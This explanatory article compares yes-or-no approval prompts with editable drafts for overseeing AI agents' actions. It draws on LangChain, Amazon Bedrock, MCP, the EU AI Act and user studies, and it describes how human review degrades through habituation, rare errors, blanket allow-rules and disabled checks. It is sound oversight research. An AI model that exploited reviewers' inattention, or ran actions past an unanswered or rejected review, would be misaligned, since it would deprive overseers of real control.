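# Editable suggestions and approve-or-deny prompts in human oversight of AI actions

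## What does each design ask of the person?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often make the software pause and show an action to a person before it takes effect. Engineers call this a "human in the loop". Other forms of human oversight include watching an agent while it runs and checking its work afterwards.

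Software can present an agent's proposal in two basic ways. An *approve-or-deny prompt* is a dialog that shows a proposed action and accepts only a yes or a no. An *editable suggestion* is a proposed action, text or plan that the person can change before it takes effect. Many products mix the two. Under either design, the person has to understand what the agent is about to do and catch anything wrong with it. Much of the evidence on which design helps more comes from permission dialogs on phones and computers, code completion, and alerts in hospital software, all of which are older than agents.

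The pause for review works in much the same way across products. A language model cannot send an email by itself, so it produces a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a function (say, "send email") and fills in its arguments: recipient, subject, body, attachment. A program around the model reads the request and runs the function. The pause happens before the program runs the function, when nothing has yet happened outside the conversation. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes software that checks each tool call against the developer's policy, halts the agent if the policy requires review, saves the agent's state and waits for a decision.

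### One email, four interfaces

Suppose a person asks an agent to send a supplier the budget for a joint project and confirm the delivery date. The agent proposes an email to the right address, but it has mistakenly attached the internal version of the budget, which shows the company's profit margins, and given the delivery date as 14 May instead of 24 May.

The simplest design is a yes-or-no dialog. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers it as "user confirmation" in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. According to AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, the service gives the developer the function and parameter values that the agent proposes to use, and the developer decides how to display them. The dialog might show a single line announcing an email with one attachment, or every argument in full. In AWS's example, an employee using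 an HR assistant to book leave sees a three-day request with two buttons, Confirm and Reject. In the email case, a person who spots the wrong date can only reject the whole email, then explain the error in a separate message or write the email herself. She sees the wrong budget at most as a file name. The log can record the proposal and her answer, but not what she read before answering.

An editable draft shows the email much as the supplier will receive it and lets the person change it directly. She can correct the date by changing one digit, and she can replace the attachment if the designer made that field editable. In *AgentClick*, Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) describe an interface of this kind that they built for agents that otherwise run in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. Their email screen lets the user edit, delete or request a rewrite of each paragraph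 separately, and the agent sends nothing until the user confirms. The system records the edits, so someone can later see what the user changed, and it keeps any reasons she gives. In one demonstration, the user asked for emoji and a lighter tone in one reply, and the agent wrote its next reply in that style unprompted. The paper's demonstrations were walkthroughs, not a controlled study, so they show what an editable review can look like but not whether it helps people catch more errors.

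AWS also has an editable design, called "return of control". The agent fills in a form and passes it to the surrounding application, which shows it to the employee. She notices that her leave would start on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form. The application, not the agent, then carries out the request with her final values. But edits can also introduce errors, as AWS shows with the same example. The agent checks the request against her five-day balance *before* it hands over the form. If she then changes three days to 100, that check no longer covers the request, and only the application's own validation can stop it.

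A third kind of interface shows a draft that the person can change only by instructing the agent. Zhuang and colleagues describe terminal agents as working this way and complain that even a small change to a reply takes a typed instruction. For the supplier email, the person might tell the agent to correct the date to 24 May and attach the supplier's version of the budget. The agent then produces a new draft, which a careful reader has to reread in full because the agent may have altered sentences she had already checked. The method does leave a good record, because her instruction stays in the conversation and shows what she wanted, whereas changing 14 to 24 by hand leaves only the new number.

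The last of the four is a hybrid that lets the person approve, edit or reject an action. In LangChain's version, approving sends the email as written. Editing changes the arguments first (the documentation's example is a changed recipient), and rejecting skips the call and can send the agent an explanation. LangChain has since added a fourth decision, "respond", for answering a question the agent has asked.

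When a person edits an agent's tool call, the model's record of the conversation still contains the original call. Without a correction, the agent would continue as though it had sent the 14 May version. LangChain describes an automatic note to the model with the statement that "a human reviewer replaced this tool call before it ran", the arguments that ran instead, and an instruction not to repeat the original. The documentation also advises people to edit conservatively, since a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again, which could send the supplier a second email.

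If the person does nothing, the email normally stays unsent under all four designs. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the toolkit's guide for Python programmers, when the software pauses once per call, an unanswered request stays pending indefinitely and the tool runs only after an answer arrives. But a developer can write a rule, which the reviewer never sees, to decide which calls need a pause, and the software applies that rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review the second time, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.

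### What the platforms recommend

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the major platforms as moving beyond plain approve-or-reject gates. Their report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the *2026 Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research, cites Amazon's two modes and LangChain's decision types (three, by their count) as examples. In all of these designs, they say, an agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision.

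The advice on human review in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, covers confirming or denying a tool call but not changing it. *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 version of the standard, states that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. It also states that applications should present confirmation prompts and show the user a tool's inputs before the call goes out. Showing the inputs is meant to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks, which are the danger with the internal budget.

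Editing also appears in the standard's rules for *sampling*, a feature that lets an outside server ask the user's application to run a language model on its behalf. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), applications should let users view and edit the prompt before it goes to the model, and should present the model's response for review. The protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in that same July version, so new software should not adopt it, though it stays in the standard for at least twelve months.

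All of this is advice. The protocol does not prescribe an interface, so developers can add editing to tool calls. A developer who does only what the guidance on tools recommends will have a yes-or-no dialog that shows the full arguments.

### One keystroke either way

Letting people edit a suggested command does not guarantee that they review it. In March 2024, the software developer Simon Willison released a small tool that turns a plain-language request into a terminal command. *llm cmd undo last git commit* (Willison, 2024) explains that the tool places the command in the terminal without running it, so the user can edit it, press Enter to run it, or press Ctrl-C to cancel. For example, a user can ask how to undo the last "commit" in Git, the system that programmers use to track versions of their files. A user who knows Git can check and adjust the suggested command, but pressing Enter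 runs it even if the user does not know Git. Willison called the tool "very dangerous" and told people not to use it unless they were fluent in the terminal and understood what it was doing for them.

The supplier email has the same weakness. Pressing Send on an untouched draft takes as much effort as pressing Yes in a dialog, and either one sends out the internal budget. In both cases, nobody can tell from the log whether the person checked the email and found it right or never looked at it.

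Forms with values already filled in raise the same difficulty. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can request information from the user through a feature called *elicitation*. Applications that support default values should fill them in, and they must let the user review and modify the answers before sending. The user's response then counts as "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means that the user closed the dialog without making a choice. Separating refusal from dismissal is useful because a yes-or-no log can easily confuse them. But "accept" covers both weighing every field and clicking Submit on the defaults. There are reasons to expect many people to do the latter, including habituation, the fading of attention to a recurring signal, and anchoring, the pull of a first proposal on a person's later judgment.

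Some actions leave little to edit. A request to delete a file may have only one argument, the file's location. Changing it would delete a different file, which is rarely what a person who objects wants. She needs to know whether the file matters and whether a copy exists, and then a yes or no is enough. LangChain uses file deletion as its example of a tool call to reject with an explanation to the agent.

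Some designs allow only approval or rejection even when the action contains text that a person could edit. In LangChain's sample policy, a person may edit a file before the agent writes it, but may only approve or reject a database command, which needs a database administrator's consent. The command in the example deletes all orders from before 2025, and an administrator could easily change the date. The documentation gives no reason for the restriction. One plausible reason is that a typing mistake in such a command could delete more data than the agent's version would have. Disabling edits also means that the command that runs is exactly the one the administrator was shown when she approved it.

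### Automation bias and the legal standard

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Acting on a wrong proposal is an error of commission. For example, a person confirms 14 May because the draft gives that date, although her calendar shows the 24th. Overlooking a problem because the aid didn't flag it is an error of omission. If her email program usually warns her about internal attachments but this time does not, she might assume the attachment is safe to send and reveal the company's margins to the supplier.

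Both errors can occur under both designs. Prompts that appear only for some actions can lead to errors of omission, since a person who is used to being asked about risky steps may assume that any step without a prompt was safe. Editing may lead to the same error in a different way. After correcting the date, the person may feel that she has reviewed the whole email and send it with the wrong budget.

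Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and understand the system well enough to detect anomalies. They must also have the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

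These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that writes routine business email would usually fall outside both groups. Article 14 is still a good standard for judging its interface, because it covers the person's understanding as well as her powers.

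An approve-or-deny prompt lets the person disregard an output, and an editable draft also lets her override part of it and keep the rest. Both work only when the agent pauses, so interrupting it partway through a series of unreviewed steps requires a separate control, such as a stop button.

Understanding and awareness are harder to provide, because adding a button does not produce them. A legal study, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. This matters for the choice between prompts and drafts, because if the layout of a dialog, or the number of dialogs a person must answer in a day, leads her to approve without checking, a warning about automation bias does not remove the cause.

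## How can one tell whether a review is real?

When people review an agent's actions, the easiest thing to count is the *acceptance rate*, the share of all proposals, good and bad, that the reviewer lets through. It is very weak evidence of whether the reviews do any good.

A reviewer's acceptance rate doesn't show whether the review is real. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 emails a month for a sales office, and 30 of them contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong delivery date or the internal version of a budget. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, so her acceptance rate is 97%. Her colleague refuses 3% at random without reading any. His acceptance rate is also about 97%, but on average he stops only one of the bad emails, and the other 29 go out. The share of correct decisions is hardly more useful, because the colleague is right about 94% of the time and somebody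 who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time.

Logs of edited drafts have the same weakness. The *edit rate* is the share of drafts that a person changes, and the *edit distance* is the number of characters or words she has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her final version. Neither measures how important a change is. Changing 14 May to 24 May alters one character and may prevent a missed delivery, while rewriting the greeting can alter thirty characters without preventing any mistake.

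A heavy rewrite doesn't prove that the draft contained errors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a clinician would have to add to and remove from AI-drafted replies to patients to match a reply that a clinician had written. In one dataset, only about 7% of the content in drafts from small, unadapted models matched the clinician's reply, although about half matched at the level of broad themes such as empathy or medical planning. This is a sensible way to estimate editing work, but sound replies can differ a lot in wording and detail, so a clinician who rewrites most of a draft may be removing errors or just putting it in her own words.

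A record of what people do on screen isn't enough to tell whether a review is real, since someone who clicks nothing for a minute may be reading closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent while recording their gaze, heart activity and clicks. The agent sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks, and participants often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one user described long exchanges with an AI, mostly typing "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had failed.

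### Catch rate, false refusal rate and d′

To judge a review, one must know which proposals were bad, either by planting errors or by having experts check a sample afterwards. The *catch rate* is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops or corrects, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of good proposals that she blocks or spoils. Both are needed, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. For this reason, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) reported both unsafe and legitimate approvals when they tested approval screens for agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*.

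Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, combines the two rates. Imagine that every proposal gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Good proposals mostly look fine and bad ones mostly look worse, but the two groups overlap. She refuses whatever looks worse than some threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. Her *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which apply when both groups are equally spread out. In terms of reviewing, they are:

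d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell good from bad at all. A positive c means that she is reluctant to refuse, and a negative c means that she refuses readily. (Psychologists call a positive c "conservative", which is confusing here, because a reviewer with a high c lets more through.)

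Suppose that in March a reviewer catches 15 of the 30 bad emails and refuses 65 of the 970 good ones. Then an internal budget reaches a supplier, and her manager is furious. In April she catches 25 of 30 bad emails, but she also refuses 299 good ones.

| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 |
| Reviewer in March | 50% | 6.7% | 1.50 | 0.75 |
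| Reviewer in April | 83% | 31% | 1.47 | −0.23 |
| Reviewer in May, with a better screen | 83% | 6.7% | 2.47 | 0.27 |

Her d′ barely changed between March and April. She got no better at telling bad emails from good ones and only lowered her threshold, which gave the office ten more catches but 234 more blocked emails. That may be worth it if a leaked budget is expensive enough. Her d′ goes up in May, when the office gives her a screen that opens the attachment beside the text, and she keeps her April catch rate while her false refusal rate returns to its March level.

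A change of screen can make people both better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones and more ready to refuse. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a plain approval prompt caught 45% of the unsafe actions and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. With the most informative of the four screens, they caught 76% and refused 14%. Calculated from the pooled counts, d′ (how well people told the actions apart) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and c (their reluctance to refuse) fell from 0.75 to 0.19. If c had stayed at 0.75, the rise in d′ would have brought the catch rate to only about 55%.

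Reviewers can also become more suspicious without catching more errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another AI's restaurant recommendations, with or without a *trace*, a written account of the steps that AI claimed to have taken. The models caught nearly every planted error whatever the trace looked like. But as the trace grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. These reviewers were machines, so the result doesn't carry over to people, but anyone who counted only the caught errors would have missed the problem.

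An interface can change people's decision threshold without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, with various kinds of AI help or none. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. Those who knew more about such puzzles shifted just as much, though the participants were members of the public, not professional reviewers. The experiment also gives a reason not to use time as a measure of care. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation, but were no more accurate.

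A low d′ may result from the dialog rather than the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task and distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are accessible in time from whether the person can notice them. When a dialog shows the budget only as a file name, even a careful reader can't see the cue.

### Scoring edits

An approve-or-deny prompt has four possible outcomes, since the proposal is good or bad and the person approves or denies it. Editing allows more outcomes than that. If an email says 14 May when it should say 24 May, the person can correct the date, leave it as it is, or notice that something is wrong but change it to 25 May. She can also introduce an error into a correct email.

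Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts in a month, 30 of which contain a mistake. Of those 30, she corrects 18, changes 4 without fixing them properly, and leaves the mistake in 8. She noticed a problem in 22 of them, or 73%, but her catch rate is 60% because she removed only 18 of the mistakes. If she also spoils 10 of the 970 good drafts, her false refusal rate is about 1%. These rates can't be worked out from her edit rate, because she might have changed 400 drafts that month, mostly to make the greeting warmer, including some of the 8 in which she left the mistake.

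A fair test has to score the final version against the right answer. If an email has both a wrong date and a wrong attachment, the test should count each error separately. Otherwise, a person who fixes the date but still sends the wrong attachment gets credit for catching the problem. Signal detection theory fits editing only if one first reduces each case to a yes or no, such as whether the person changed the part that mattered. The test then has to count wrong corrections separately.

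Error rates alone are not enough to compare the two designs, because the same rate can mean different harm. Wrongly denying a good email delays it, while a bad edit sends it out with a new mistake. After a denial, though, someone still has to write the correct email and may get it wrong, so a comparison that ends at the reviewer's decision makes the approve-or-deny prompt look better than it is. It is better to count the correct and incorrect emails sent by the end of the task and measure how long the work took.

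### When bad proposals are rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom turns up, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 demonstration by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% of searches did. In an airport-scanner game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

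Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in daily work. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readings had no consequences for patients and fewer radiologists took part. But the researchers could hardly have made cancers that common in a clinic, because the sudden increase would have revealed the experiment.

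Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. Attention also matters. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 people during a long search to ask whether their minds had wandered. Mind wandering accounted for much of the effect in most of their analyses, though they still think rarity does some harm directly.

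This matters for experiments on agent oversight, because many of them need bad proposals to be common to collect enough data. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposals were malicious, which they name as a limitation. The invented email reviewer, with a d′ of about 1.5, catches 83% at her April threshold and 50% at her March threshold. If a study with many bad proposals led her to use the April threshold and ordinary office work led her to use the March one, the published catch rate would be far higher than her rate in daily use, even though her ability had not changed.

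The effect probably runs in the same direction when people review an agent's emails or commands, since boredom and long runs of good proposals are part of the job, but its size is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right, and a person who approves an agent's emails rarely learns that quickly. In some related sorting tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline cases as targets.

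Adding reviewers does not always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more. Voting cancels out errors only when each voter is right more than half the time.

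Rarity also changes how often a refusal is correct. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring medical AI, gives the example of software that detects 94% of blood clots in the lung and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its flags are false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to a person who catches 94% of bad emails and refuses 5% of good ones. If 3% of the emails are bad, nearly two thirds of her refusals are mistakes, compared with about one in twenty in an experiment where half the emails are bad.

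Planting known errors is one way to measure catch rates on the job. Many countries require airports to use a system that projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. But planting errors also changes the catch rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added known targets to a search task and found that people then missed fewer of the real ones, mainly when the planted targets resembled them. An office that plants wrong dates will get better at catching wrong dates, but may learn little about how well it checks attachments.

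### Testing understanding

Catching an error is different from understanding an action. A reviewer might refuse the supplier email because 14 May is a public holiday, without knowing that a budget is attached. Another might know exactly what the email does and why the budget matters, but still overlook one wrong digit.

The most direct test is for a researcher to hide the screen after the decision and ask the reviewer who will receive the email, which version of the budget it contains and what the supplier will be able to see. The last question is the most useful, because a person can answer the others by remembering words from the screen. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, comprehension test scores rose from 57% with the plain prompt to 82% with the most informative screen.

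A researcher can also ask the reviewer to explain what the agent did and why she refused. Chen and colleagues counted a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer rejected a bad recommendation and named the requirement it violated. Their AI reviewers did so for 98% of the errors they caught. The same test would expose a person who stops the supplier email because she dislikes its tone. Explanations also help with false refusals, because they can identify problems that the screen's designer can fix. When the evidence did not show which restaurant each review was about, roughly 60% of the AI reviewers' wrongful rejections cited that problem.

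Finally, a reviewer should know how much to trust her own judgment. If she is *well calibrated*, she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. Researchers often measure this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A person who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

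However, the score mixes calibration with accuracy. In the same approval experiment, it improved from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the most informative screen, while correct decisions rose from 68% to 81%. People who always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy would have scored about 0.217 and 0.155. Better decisions alone can therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, so the scores are poor evidence that people became better judges of their own reliability. To test that, a researcher would have to compare confidence with accuracy directly, especially for the bad proposals that people approved.

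All of these tests can disturb what they measure. Dewis and colleagues suspect that their questions about mind wandering pulled people's attention back to the task. A reviewer who expects a quiz after every email will read more carefully than usual, so questions meant to measure her normal understanding should be rare and unannounced.

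## Why do people click through repeated yes-or-no prompts?

Claude Code is a programming agent that changes files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic, the AI company that makes it, originally set it to wait for a yes or no before doing either. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so the command could not run.

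Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a run of ordinary ones, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, people given a plain prompt caught 45% of the malicious items, but those items made up half of what they reviewed. Anthropic's test was much closer to daily work.

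The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught could mean that testers got worse at spotting danger, or that they became more reluctant to refuse anything. For example, if they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session and 0.5% later, their d′, a measure of how well they told bad commands from good, would be about 0.93 both times. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right. Careless testers may also be overrepresented among those who had passed 50 prompts, because someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random.

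Anthropic's testers were probably less careful than they would be at home, because they worked in an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in laboratory research on browser warnings. In one experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those logging in to their own bank accounts did. But Anthropic's testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful.

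Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. The check blocked far more of the same commands than people did, which supported that decision. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The experiment compared people with software, and nobody in it could edit the command, so it can't show whether people would have given an editable one more attention.

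Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate proves little on its own, and users push back far more often when the agent shows them a whole plan. Their settings are more revealing. Users can write an *allow-rule*, a standing instruction to run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything that ran through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a Python program can also delete or send files. The share with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

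So the 97% covers only the prompts that people have not yet turned off. If a user has set a blanket rule, a dangerous command no longer triggers a prompt.

A person might approve a command without checking it for at least three reasons. Her attention may have faded, so that she looks at the prompt but takes in little of it. She may have reasonably guessed that this command is as harmless as the last hundred. Or she may be busy with something else and want the dialog gone. The log shows the same "yes" in each case, but the remedies differ. Changing how the dialog looks may revive her attention, for example, but it won't make an unnecessary prompt useful.

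### Fading attention

According to one long-standing theory of habituation, the brain forms a model of something it has seen and automatically compares the thing with that model the next time it appears. When the two match, the response weakens without the person deciding to ignore anything. The response partly returns after a rest.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used a brain scanner to study how people respond to repeated warnings. On five consecutive days, fifteen people viewed security warnings mixed with ordinary software screens, each for three seconds. Some warnings appeared unchanged four times a day. As they recurred, activity in the visual areas of the brain fell, and the average number of points people's eyes settled on per image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough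 to offset the decline. Participants had to rate how serious each warning was, so they could not simply skip it. But lying in a scanner and viewing 260 images a day with nothing at stake is very different from approving commands at work.

The same researchers therefore ran a field experiment over three working weeks. They gave 102 students access to an app store that supposedly had no connection to the research, and asked them to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be able to do. The students had to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on these rules before they started, and were warned in the instructions that they could lose course credit if they ignored the rules too often.

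Students who saw a warning that always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at first, but 55% by the end. They saw only about five warnings a day, so the drop was not caused by an unrealistically high rate of warnings. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of a refusal by nearly 3%, and these reductions compounded over roughly 70 warnings.

A second group, assigned at random, saw warnings whose look kept changing, and its refusal rate fell only to 76%. Both groups faced the same risks and consequences, so at least part of the difference must come from attention. The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules, since the apps were in fact safe. But it is hard to see how they could have assumed that the next warning would be harmless, when more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

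Anthropic's swapped command has a precedent in a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise. The researchers had online workers click through the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A year later, the same group found that showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who noticed a change by about two-thirds.

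Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that habituation to everyday notifications may carry over to security warnings. If they are right, a person could tire of an agent's prompts before she has seen many of them, because she has been getting phone and email notifications all day.

### Reading without understanding

Some people never look at a permission screen, and many of those who do misunderstand it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that Android then showed before installing an app. It listed everything the app would be able to do, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In an online survey of 308 people, about 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app, and again 17% looked. Another 42% knew about the list but didn't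 look at it, though three of those ten people said they used to look. The remaining 42% didn't know the list existed, although about 90% of apps showed one.

The survey also asked each person what three permissions, picked at random, allowed an app to do. Only 3% got all three right. Some of the wording was misleading: the permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. In the interviews, people looked at an app they already used and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To tell that an app couldn't do something, a person had to know that a separate permission for it existed and was missing from the list.

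Someone reading an agent's command is in a similar position. She may understand every word and still not know the limits of what it can affect. Refusing a request doesn't prove that a person understood it, either. Of the 25 people Felt and colleagues interviewed, five could describe an app they had turned down because of its permissions, but two of those five did very badly when asked to explain what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the interviewees knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well, and people like them could warn others in app reviews. An agent's prompt usually has only one reader, so nobody else can warn her about a problem she misses.

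### Browser warnings that people obey

People don't click through every kind of warning, so repetition alone can't explain what they do. Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings, using data that Firefox and Chrome collected in May and June 2013. Users could either leave the page or click through to it.

| What the browser warned about | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
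|---|---|---|
| Harmful software on the site | 7% | 23% |
| A fake site built to trick visitors | 9% | 18% |
| A site whose identity the browser could not confirm | 33% | 70% |

One reason for the spread is that some warnings are right more often than others. Nearly all warnings about harmful or fake sites were correct. Warnings about identity depend on a site's *certificate*, a digital document that vouches for it, and certificates can fail for many innocent reasons, such as a badly configured server. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. People who click through these warnings may be making a fair judgment.

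Chrome's users clicked through identity warnings twice as often as Firefox's, a difference that the warnings' accuracy can't explain. Firefox's design included a picture of a policeman and called the connection "untrusted". It also remembered a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome warned again on every visit. Remembering decisions can lower the click-through rate even when users behave the same way. If a person leaves one suspicious site for good and visits another nine times, she clicks through nine warnings out of ten in Chrome but one out of two in Firefox. Chrome also blocked certain important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed some of the warnings that people would have been most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

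Akhawe and Felt suspect that people make up their minds once, after which another button changes little. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning, while Chrome required one, and 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks made the third. Getting past a warning about harmful software took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome's users got past it more often. This suggests that adding an "Are you sure?" dialog after the first yes to an agent's prompt would do little good.

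The browsers' users were not assigned to designs at random, so the table doesn't show how much design matters on its own, but it does show that people don't always ignore warnings. Here too, people can obey a warning without understanding it. Lemos (2015), in *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, reported that when Google researchers later redesigned a warning to steer people towards the safe choice, many more followed the advice, but relatively few understood the threat.

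### Alerts in hospital software

Hospital staff have faced repeated prompts for longer than programmers have. *Clinical decision support* is software that alerts clinicians, advises them or pre-fills their orders. If a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, the software may show an alert that she must answer before continuing. She *overrides* the alert if she dismisses it and keeps the prescription.

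Clinicians override most drug alerts. An influential 2006 review put override rates at between 49% and 96%, and they have not clearly fallen since. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which pooled earlier research, starts from the finding that prescribers override most drug interaction alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates can exceed 90%.

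The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", a term that covers more than one thing. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate *overload* from *desensitisation*. Overload means that clinicians get so many alerts, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. Desensitisation means that they respond to an alert when it is new, but respond less as they get used to it. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations or cancer screening, and 330,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

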